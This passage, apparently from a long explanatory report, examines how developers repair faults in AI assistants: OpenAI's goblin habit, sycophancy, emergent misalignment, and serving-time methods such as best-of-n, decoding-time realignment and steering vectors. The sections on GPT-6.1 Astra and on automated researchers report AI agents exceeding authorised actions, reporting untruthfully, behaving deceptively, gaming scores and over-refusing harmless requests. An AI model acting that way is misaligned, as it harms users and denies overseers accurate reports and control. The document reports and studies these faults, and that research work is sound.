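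OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes address the cause, but they work only for models that haven't yet gone through the affected training, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with it, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first encouraged it.

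OpenAI's staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Retraining the model to remove a silly metaphor would have been excessive, so they added an instruction to the developer prompt. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". It exempts only creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

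Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the ban appears twice in the same document. According to NDTV's *OpenAI's New AI Models Ordered To Never Talk About 'Goblins'*, the full instructions run to more than 3,500 words and also discourage emojis and em dashes, so OpenAI used the prompt to handle other matters of style too. The ban is broader than the problem, since OpenAI had found most mentions of frogs legitimate, but the instruction covers every animal, including one that might have made a useful comparison.

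### What the instruction left in place

When Facebook set the coefficient for angry reactions to zero, those reactions stopped adding to any post's score, whatever Facebook's network predicted. OpenAI's instruction only counteracts GPT-5.5's weights, which still make "goblin" more likely than OpenAI wants.

OpenAI published a command for people who wanted the creatures back. It removes every line containing "goblins" from Codex's stored instructions and starts the program with the rest. Facebook could also have reversed its change, but it would have had to put the preference back into the formula, whereas a Codex user only has to remove the text that suppresses the habit. Any other product that runs GPT-5.5 without the instruction has the habit from the start.

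Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), assumed from the line in the prompt that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. When LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction, it found more uses of words such as "gremlin" and "troll", according to Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’*. People who used GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate their computer, also complained that it mentioned goblins. One, the Google employee Barron Roth, posted logs in which an agent used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean something like "thingy".

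There is little evidence on how well the ban worked inside Codex. OpenAI gives no count from before and after. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* mentions one post on X reporting that the goblin talk continued after the update meant to curb it. This suggests that the suppression was incomplete, but doesn't show how often the instruction failed.

The only independent test seems to be *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author asked five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, short questions with and without the Codex prompt, mostly ten times each. The table shows how often the models answered "goblin" to two of the questions.

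| Model | Favourite word, g to n: no prompt | Codex prompt | Creature starting with G: no prompt | Codex prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prompt eliminated "goblin" as a favourite word, but GPT-5.4 named a goblin as its creature only when the prompt was present. GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the ban, never answered "goblin" with or without the prompt, so the test cannot show whether the ban suppressed anything in it. The prompt did reverse GPT-5.5's answer to whether goblins were good or bad, which its writers presumably never considered. The model answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The two conditions also differ by thousands of words of coding instructions, so the ban may not have caused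 the reversal.

The author took the shortage of goblins as evidence against a cause in training, and leaned towards the view that coding personas sometimes trigger them. The first inference is weak. A model that used "goblin" in a quarter of its answers would still produce none in about one of every 18 sets of ten attempts, and a one-word answer cannot include the metaphors that OpenAI's reward had favoured. OpenAI's data are better evidence, although outsiders cannot check them.

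One commenter under the post had asked GPT-5.5 in the web app for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked its goblin joke. It then mentioned goblins every other turn. Another commenter recalled that programmers' slang has long been full of names for such creatures. That may explain why the words were there for a reward to amplify, but not why they became more common with each new model.

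### Waiting for a model without the habit

OpenAI found the cause between the launch of GPT-5.4 and 29 April, when it published its explanation. GPT-5.5, released the week before the explanation, still had the habit. The next models used in Codex were versions of GPT-5.6 and date from July, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). If these were the first that OpenAI trained without the faulty reward, the repair reached Codex users between two and four and a half months after the company found the cause, and about eight months after the first measurements in November.

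A change to the prompt is much quicker, though it can also be delayed. Codex comes with a copy of its instructions, and after OpenAI revised them for GPT-5.6, the stable version still contained the old ones. *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, by sayan-oai, explains this and prepares the new text for the next minor release.

Nobody seems to have published a count of creature words for any model after GPT-5.5. Removing the reward stops it from amplifying the habit but does not by itself lower the rate a new model learns from its example answers, so the result depends heavily on how well those answers are filtered. OpenAI could build that filter because it knew which words to look for. A reward for warmth could spread flattery in the same way, but no word list would find it.

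*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) addresses the harder problem of finding a side effect that nobody has named yet. A language model auditor reads a set of training examples and predicts what surprising change, if any, they would cause. A judge then compares the prediction with the answers of a model trained on those examples. If auditors become good at this, a developer could discover a problem like the goblin habit before training a model on the data that would cause it.

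By late November 2026 OpenAI's newest models were the Sol and Astra versions of GPT-6.2. The main complaint in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* is that Astra often misjudges what its users want. If people have stopped complaining about goblins, the filter may have worked, or an instruction may still be hiding the habit.

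## Training sycophancy out of a model

OpenAI could tolerate goblins until its next model was ready, but sycophancy was more urgent because the version of GPT-4o that the company restored in April 2025 still flattered people. The next repair came with GPT-5 in August, just over three months after the rollback.

### GPT-5's reward against flattery

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, outlines the method. OpenAI took conversations typical of real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In the earlier example with one candid and one flattering answer, the thumbs-up signal raised flattery to 54 per cent. A sycophancy score that takes 1.0 off the flattering answer's reward would lower that to 14 per cent, even with the thumbs-up signal in place.

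On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also sampled answers from real traffic in early A/B tests and found that sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. OpenAI says prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than post-training does, though it gives no figures for prompts.

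There are two reasons to be careful with the GPT-5 figures. First, OpenAI does not say whether it graded the test answers in the same way as the training answers. If it did, GPT-5 may partly have learned to please the grader, much as GPT-4o had learned to please users who could click a thumbs-up button. Second, GPT-5 was a new model, so the comparison reflects everything that changed between the two models, not just the sycophancy training. GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and it also did worse on tests of whether it puts the operator's instructions ahead of a user's. No evidence links these results to the sycophancy reward, but a company that replaces a whole model gets the new one's faults along with its improvements.

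Sycophancy was still common a year later. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in five-exchange conversations in which a simulated user pressed for agreement or praise. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave in or flattered in 27.4 per cent of the 390 conversations written to provoke sycophancy, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half or more. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because the team favoured scenarios that another model had already failed.

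### The cost of retraining

GPT-4o's worst flattery came from post-training, so OpenAI could in principle have kept the pre-trained model and redone only the post-training, which would have been much cheaper than starting over. OpenAI's system card gives no computing figures for GPT-5, but a common rule of thumb allows a rough estimate. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per model weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

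The table assumes a network that uses 100 billion numbers per token, chips that perform 400 trillion operations a second in practice, rent of $3 per chip-hour, and 1,000-token answers.

| Job | Tokens | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15 trillion | 6.3 million | $19 million |
| Preference training on 300,000 pairs of answers | 600 million | 250 | $750 |
| Corrective fine-tune on 2,400 examples | 2.4 million | 1 | $3 |

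A fine-tune is brief further training on a small set of examples. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the two smaller data sizes. The 300,000 pairs are from the training of Tülu 3, an open model, and the 2,400 examples are from the paper's own repair.

The table's middle row covers only one stage of post-training. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate huge numbers of practice answers, and there seems to be no public figure for what that costs OpenAI or Anthropic. A frontier company's post-training may therefore cost thousands of times more than the table suggests.

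Even the small repair costs far more than $3, because someone has to find out which 2,400 examples work. In one of their larger experiments, Chen and colleagues let twelve AI agents search for a week with eight chips each, or about 16,000 chip-hours in total. Each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. The human researchers they hired for comparison cost $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for a single untested idea.

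Testing and release add time as well as money. The update of ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 may be a better guide to how long a repair takes than the gap between the rollback and GPT-5, which was longer because OpenAI was building a whole new model. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and found that it gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers to people in distress than the version of 15 August. The two versions are seven weeks apart, though the work may have started earlier.

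### New faults from ordinary-looking data

Retraining can also make a model more sycophantic even when nobody has rewarded flattery. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in OLMo 3, an open model whose training stages outsiders can study one by one. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, they measured how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user insisted the answer was wrong. This rate more than doubled during preference training and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

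OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which follows from the formula for reinforcement learning. Solving that formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β × log(p(y|x)/q(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare a preferred answer a with a rejected answer b:

r(x,a) − r(x,b) = β × [log(p(a|x)/q(a|x)) − log(p(b|x)/q(b|x))]

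DPO trains the model to make the right-hand side large for each pair. The developer needs only pairs of answers with one marked as better, not a separate reward signal.

An easy way to get such pairs is to take the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a small model. For OLMo 3, the large model was more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Training a student model on the pairs pushes it towards whatever distinguishes the preferred teacher from the other, apparently including its sycophancy, even when the answers are about something else. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the student became. If the preferred teacher's rate is 20 per cent, for example, the student should become more sycophantic when the other teacher's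 rate is 2 per cent than when it is 10 per cent.

A filter might not catch sycophancy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a search for it in the same training data, using language-model judges and probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal activity). Neither method found much sign of it. Unlike the goblin habit, sycophancy may not be visible in any single example. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that no training fix for sycophancy is yet established.

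That verdict seems a little harsh on GPT-5, which did improve by OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI rewarded the model for its own behaviour in realistic conversations, whereas developers who filter training data judge only the data and hope that good behaviour will follow. A developer who uses DPO can at least compare the teachers' sycophancy rates before training and test the student after each stage.

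### Undoing a fault with 140 examples

Some faults go away with surprisingly little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied one such fault, which other researchers had discovered. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A similar model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

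Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. They measured its behaviour with 44 questions and an automated grader that looked for malice or encouragement of crime. After 35 steps, using at most 140 examples, secure code had reduced the share of malicious answers to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps.

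Their explanation is that the network learns many characters during pre-training, including unpleasant ones. Training on bad code strengthens one of the unpleasant characters, because a malicious speaker is more likely to write bad code. On this account, a little good data is enough to weaken it again because the network still contains the original assistant character.

Sycophancy may be harder to repair than a fault introduced by a brief fine-tune, the only kind Wang and colleagues say their result covers. GPT-4o's flattery came from a long training process with many signals. Even in their experiment, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original level within 180 steps when tested on a broader set of questions. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so unrelated good examples mostly stopped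 the fault from spreading beyond code and did less to fix the insecure code itself.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model's behaviour worse. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request sometimes recommended suicide without being asked, and fine-tuning it on benign answers written by people made this worse. A company planning a quick corrective fine-tune therefore needs to test for much more than the fault it wants to remove. Monitoring the network's internal activity might help. Wang and colleagues found that one pattern of activity associated with toxic characters grew stronger when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still detected no malicious answers.

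### Repairs found by AI researchers

Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to know whether AI agents could find such repairs themselves. They chose ten faults that already had public tests, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they picked a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) that clearly showed it.

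Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training program, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. They shared their results but never saw the test questions. A monitor rejected programs that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

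share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 25 per cent of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one test.

The best method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had not worked on, and the gains held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. Most of the improvement also remained in an audit for which another language model invented new scenarios. But "mitigate" is the right word in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, because the best method for sycophancy closed only 26.4 per cent of the gap.

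The results behind that average varied widely. The method closed 67.7 per cent of the gap on feedback about users' work and 33.3 per cent on judgements about their personal conflicts. If the sycophancy tests count equally, these figures imply that it closed only about 8 per cent on the remaining test, which checks whether a user's stated belief sways the model's factual answers. The repaired model still tended to go along with users' factual errors.

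In single runs on sycophancy, the training method mattered more than the data. Agents that could only train the model to imitate good examples closed 4.5 per cent of the gap, even though they could create any examples they wanted. When they could also pull the model's probabilities towards those of a fixed copy of itself, they closed 18.7 per cent. Collecting better examples may therefore not be enough to correct a fault.

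The side effects were larger than the phrase "largely preserving general capability" in the article's summary suggests. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The repair for reward hacking also lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues' capability check did not flag these drops because, with about 200 questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the drops in instruction following could be chance, but if the results were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't quite independent, since the repairs share test questions and some starting models, but a real decline is still the most likely explanation.

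Narrow goals made the results worse. Agents scored on a single test of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test and 2 per cent on a second, but widened it on a third. The easy way to score well on disguised harmful requests was to refuse more, and one rejected method produced a model that complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests. An agent given only a sycophancy score could similarly train a model to disagree with everyone.

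In an early trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After some 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The agents had optimised for this audit, whereas Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes, so the small gap makes the agents' repair look closer to Anthropic's training than it was. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

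Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that research by AI agents may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a model that is still faulty. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this by working only on faults with established tests. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping for a luckier score. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so automated researchers would have had no test score to improve.

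### Prompting and training compared

Few studies have tested OpenAI's claim that prompts do less than post-training by comparing the two on the same models. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tried several remedies on three models and measured how much each improved truthful answers over an untreated, sycophantic run. Its own method, which uses reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, gained 32 to 46 percentage points, while a method listed as prompt-based gained 14 to 21. Having the models reason step by step often lowered the score, by up to 6.4 points, because it gave them more opportunity to focus on the user's mistaken view.

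Training did about twice as well as prompting by these figures, but a good serving-time method can evidently beat a poor form of training. One such method, which searches through several lines of reasoning while the model answers, did significantly better than fine-tuning on example answers.

The much newer models in the *FIGS* study responded strongly to prompts alone. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their conversations with a prompt that put accuracy first. They also scored 110 other conversations for coldness, meaning the model ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared about their feelings and choices. For four models they then wrote a balanced prompt, which kept the rules on accuracy and asked for proportionate warmth. For two of the models, the table shows the share of conversations that failed.

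| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt removed almost nine tenths of the sycophancy in Gemini and Astra. But it made all eight models colder, five of them significantly, and about half of the new failures were severe. The balanced prompt removed 61 per cent of Gemini's sycophantic failures and 70 per cent of Astra's without making them colder. Training reduced GPT-5's sycophancy in real use by about the same proportion. The tests are too different to compare the two methods directly, but a 70 per cent reduction by prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts can make only small corrections.

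This is the strongest evidence so far that an operator can repair much of an assistant's fault at serving time, but it has some weak points. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced prompt by hand against the same rules they used for scoring, and they present it as a demonstration of what is possible, not as a recommended fix. A language model did the scoring, though it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. Astra still failed 8 per cent of the time with the balanced prompt.

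A fix also has to last through a conversation. In the *FIGS* study, 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, usually because the user kept pressing, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them. Over five replies, the accuracy prompt cut the average rate at which models abandoned a sound position under pressure from 33 to 5 per cent. Chen and colleagues' trained repairs also kept most of their benefit in audits of up to five turns. Nobody seems to have compared the two over fifty turns or months of use, where the much larger amount of text could weaken the effect of an instruction given at the start.

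A less sycophantic model could also just be a more stubborn one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) examined how models respond when a user challenges an answer that may be right or wrong. When the researchers cut replies short, suppressing the models' tendency to give in to mistaken users also suppressed their tendency to correct real errors. When the models had room to reason, the two tendencies became distinct, and justified corrections became the larger effect. An operator who tells an assistant both to be brief and to stand its ground may therefore get one that won't admit mistakes.

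The usual tests for sycophancy can fail to detect obstinacy. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports training models with several methods and testing whether they held a position under repeated pressure. The paper notes that a model that never changed its answer would do well in two of its three test settings. Training a model to improve such a score would therefore reward obstinacy. Adjusting a network's internal activity to reduce sycophancy carries the same risk. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) found that this also made a model less willing to agree that the Earth is round.

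The *FIGS* results are reassuring on this point. Some of the simulated users gave real evidence for their view, and none of the eight models refused to change its mind when it should have, with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. The accuracy prompt made the models unsympathetic but not contrary. Their lack of sympathy could be easier to fix, with a few more sentences in the prompt, than a trained habit of disagreeing.

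Training affects every product that uses the model, including those whose developers wrote no prompt against flattery. Prompting also adds to the effect of training, since OpenAI had been training its models against sycophancy for at least a year before Pulipaka and colleagues' prompt cut Astra's failures by a further 70 per cent.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had meant to use the model in ChatGPT and Codex to carry out long tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking first, and it did not always report its actions truthfully. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying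 the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It also behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI had also been trying to fix an older fault that Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on this. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within safe limits. This resembles what happened with the thumbs-up signal, because a reward for finishing difficult tasks can also favour a model that works around a missing permission, unless another signal penalises that strongly enough.

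OpenAI could have released the model with an instruction to ask before acting and to report honestly, much as it had released GPT-5.5 with an instruction banning goblins. But an unwanted goblin does no harm, whereas an agent that deletes a file or enters someone else's system may do something nobody can reverse. If a model exceeded its authority in 2 of every 100 tasks and an instruction prevented nine tenths of these cases, a service handling a million tasks a day would still have 2,000 of them daily. False reports add to the harm because users rely on the model's reports to notice that something has gone wrong.

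The company could also have limited the model's tools or required approval for each step, neither of which relies on the model to obey. But these measures would have made a model meant to work alone much less useful. OpenAI has not said whether it tried them or why it rejected them. Its decision is therefore evidence of what it considered good enough for release, but it doesn't prove that no serving-time fix would have worked. The company was also under unusual scrutiny that month because its agents had broken into outside systems, although Mint notes that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the latest incident.

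Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and repair it with further reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. The tests had found the faults before release, so OpenAI had no users to switch back and no conversations to worry about, and customers kept using GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by late November. If OpenAI built it from the shelved model, the retraining took about two months at most. Given users' complaints about the new version, it is unclear whether the training fixed its predecessor's tendency to act without permission.

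## Making an assistant adjustable at serving time

The repairs to assistants described so far changed either the text a model receives or its weights. An operator can also intervene while the model is producing an answer. The operator can have the model write several answers and show only the best (best-of-n selection), combine the probabilities of two versions of the model (decoding-time realignment), or change the activity inside the network (activation steering). Each method gives the operator a number to adjust between requests, much as X can adjust a coefficient in its feed's formula. If any of them works well, an assistant does have a counterpart to that formula.

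### Ranking several drafts

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a separate program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, but it could also be a weighted sum like X's or Stray and colleagues' formula for posts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) calls best-of-n selection perhaps the most widely used method of its kind.

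An operator who finds the assistant too flattering can raise the scorer's penalty for flattery, and the next answer will reflect the change. OpenAI had a sycophancy score for training GPT-5, and a similar score could also rank drafts. Ranking drafts requires only the model's answers, not its weights, so a business that rents a model can do it without the developer's help.

In the earlier example, training with a faulty reward produced a model that flattered users 54 per cent of the time. If a scorer always ranks candid drafts above flattering ones, the user gets flattery only when all n drafts are flattering, which happens with probability 0.54ⁿ. That is 8.5 per cent with four drafts and 0.7 per cent with eight, compared with 14 per cent after retraining with the corrected reward.

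But best-of-n can only pick a good answer if one is among the drafts. The example also included a version of the model, trained with a weaker penalty for drifting, that flattered 98 per cent of the time. Four drafts would reduce that only to 92 per cent, and reaching 14 per cent would take nearly a hundred drafts. Best-of-n can make any answer at most n times as likely. With eight drafts, an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts will appear at most 8 times in 10,000, however highly the scorer rates it.

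Choosing among candidates at serving time is much easier for a feed than for an assistant. X's ranker could choose from about 1,500 posts because users had already written them, whereas an assistant has to write every candidate itself. Generating eight drafts takes about eight times as much compute as generating one, and scoring them takes more. The servers can generate the drafts in parallel, but the user can't watch the answer appear word by word, because the system can't choose a draft until all of them are finished.

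More drafts can also make the answers worse. Suppose 30 of every 100 drafts are good, and 1 is a bad draft that the scorer mistakenly rates above all the others. The user gets a good answer 30 per cent of the time with one draft and 88 per cent of the time with ten. With a hundred drafts, the scorer usually has at least one of these misleading drafts to pick, and the figure falls to 37 per cent.

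*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in school mathematics problems. For three models, the reward model's scores kept rising with the number of drafts, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. An operator who watches only these scores will miss the point at which to stop adding drafts. The paper addresses this by estimating quality with a different measure from the one that picks the answers. OpenAI lacked this separation when it used thumbs-up clicks for both training and testing.

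In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a variant of best-of-N and prove that it eliminates this exploitation of the scorer's mistakes. They measure success by how often an answer wins a comparison with another, so their proof cannot guarantee that the comparisons reward the right things. For example, a flattering answer wins if users prefer flattery.

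Even so, over-optimising a scorer at serving time does less lasting damage than doing so in training. The model's weights have not changed, so the operator can fix the fault from the next answer onward by lowering n or replacing the scorer.

### Mixing a trained model with its reference

Best-of-n needs a scorer, but an operator can also adjust the influence of a reward without having the reward at hand. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to do this by running a trained model alongside the reference model from which its reinforcement learning began. Their method follows from the formula for the ideal result of that training:

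p(y|x) = q(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, q is the reference model, p the trained one, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference. Suppose the developer had used a penalty of β/λ instead. The exponent would then be λ × r/β, and the result would be

p_λ(y|x) = q(y|x) × [exp(r(x,y)/β)]^λ / Z_λ(x)

The first formula also gives exp(r/β) = Z(x) × p(y|x)/q(y|x). Putting this into the second formula removes the reward:

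p_λ(y|x) = q(y|x)^(1−λ) × p(y|x)^λ / C(x)

C(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio between the deployed model's probabilities and the reference model's preserves the reward, even though the deployed model does not contain it. Dividing β by λ has the same effect as multiplying every reward by λ, and the operator can choose a new λ for each request.

Suppose a flattering answer has a probability of 0.5 in the reference model and 0.8 in the trained one, and the only other answer is candid. With λ at 0.5, the flattering answer gets a weight of √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.632 and the candid one √(0.5 × 0.2) = 0.316. Dividing by their sum gives the flattering answer a probability of about 0.67. Setting λ to 0 gives the user the reference model, which flatters half the time, and setting it to 2 raises the probability of flattery to 94 per cent.

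Changing λ changes the influence of everything the model learned from the reward, so using it to reduce flattery can also reduce safety. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7b, a small open model, how to make a fake credit card. It refused with λ at 1 but listed the steps with λ at 0. With λ at 10, its refusal began to lose coherence.

Liu and colleagues also derive a version for several rewards, which comes much closer to a feed's formula. The developer trains a separate model p₁, p₂ and so on for each reward, and the operator combines them with a coefficient for each:

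p(y|x) ∝ q(y|x)^(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × p₁(y|x)^λ₁ × p₂(y|x)^λ₂

In the earlier illustration of OpenAI's April 2025 update, the thumbs-up signal raised flattery from 14 to 54 per cent. If OpenAI had trained a separate model on each signal, it could have got any rate in that range by setting the thumbs-up coefficient between 0 and 1, without retraining or rolling anything back. But it would have had to plan for this before the fault appeared and run three models for every answer.

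### Where the mixture is only approximate

The formula applies to whole answers, and there are too many possible answers to add up all their probabilities. Liu and colleagues therefore mix the two models one token at a time. At each step they combine the models' probabilities for the next token, rescale the results to add up to one, and pick a token. This method ignores how much the models' probabilities differ for later tokens.

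A two-word answer shows the error. Suppose both models start with word A or word B equally often. After A, they give the same probabilities for the second word. After B, the reference model gives one word a 90 per cent probability and the trained model gives a different word a 90 per cent probability. With λ at 0.5, the token-by-token method starts with A half the time. The exact mixture starts with A 62.5 per cent of the time, because the combined weight of answers starting with B is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 times that of answers starting with A.

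The error can be much larger when λ is above 1, because the formula then extrapolates beyond the trained model. When λ is 2, the exact mixture in this example starts with A 11 per cent of the time, but the token-by-token method still starts with A half the time.

In practice the approximation often works better than this example suggests. Liu and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts and compared mixtures at various values of λ with models retrained at the corresponding penalty. When another language model judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixtures and the retrained models won about equally often, even with λ above 1. But their results diverged as λ rose above 1 on a different measure, which checks whether a model gives higher probability to the summaries people preferred.

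Running two models roughly doubles the time and memory needed for each answer. Averaging their weights into one model takes less computation, but Liu and colleagues found that it gave worse results. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the mixture. This removes the extra computation but fixes the chosen λ in the weights again, although the paper also describes an added layer meant to keep the model adjustable. Liu and colleagues suggest using mixtures to find a good penalty quickly and then retraining at that value, in which case serving-time adjustment would guide retraining rather than replace it.

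### Subtracting a direction for sycophancy

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations in one or more layers while the model answers. In 2025 Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. A later post about the method, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, describes work done in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

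Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, explain how to compute such a vector. Researchers prompt a model to answer a set of questions in a sycophantic way, then prompt it to answer without sycophancy. A second model discards answers that don't fit. The researchers then run the first model over both sets of answers, average its activations across all the words in each set, and subtract:

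v = average activation for sycophantic answers − average activation for the others

At serving time, the operator replaces each activation h in the chosen layer with h − c × v. The number c sets the strength of the change, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Computing v requires running the model but not training it. Only someone who runs the model can make this change, so a business that rents an assistant would need the developer to offer a control for c.

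*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with several ways of editing a model's weights. The comparison used Llama 3.1, a small open model, in a condition where it scored 92 out of 100 for sycophancy. The ordinary model scored 3.6 and had the same scores for general ability, so the sycophancy probably came from a prompt. The table also gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

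| Method | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Persona vector subtracted while answering | 53.7 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Training-free task vectors | 14.6 | 68.4 | 77.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 5.3 | 62.2 | 72.8 |
| Task vectors (need training) | 32.3 | 67.0 | 76.7 |
| Contrastive weight steering (needs training) | 24.9 | 68.0 | 77.6 |

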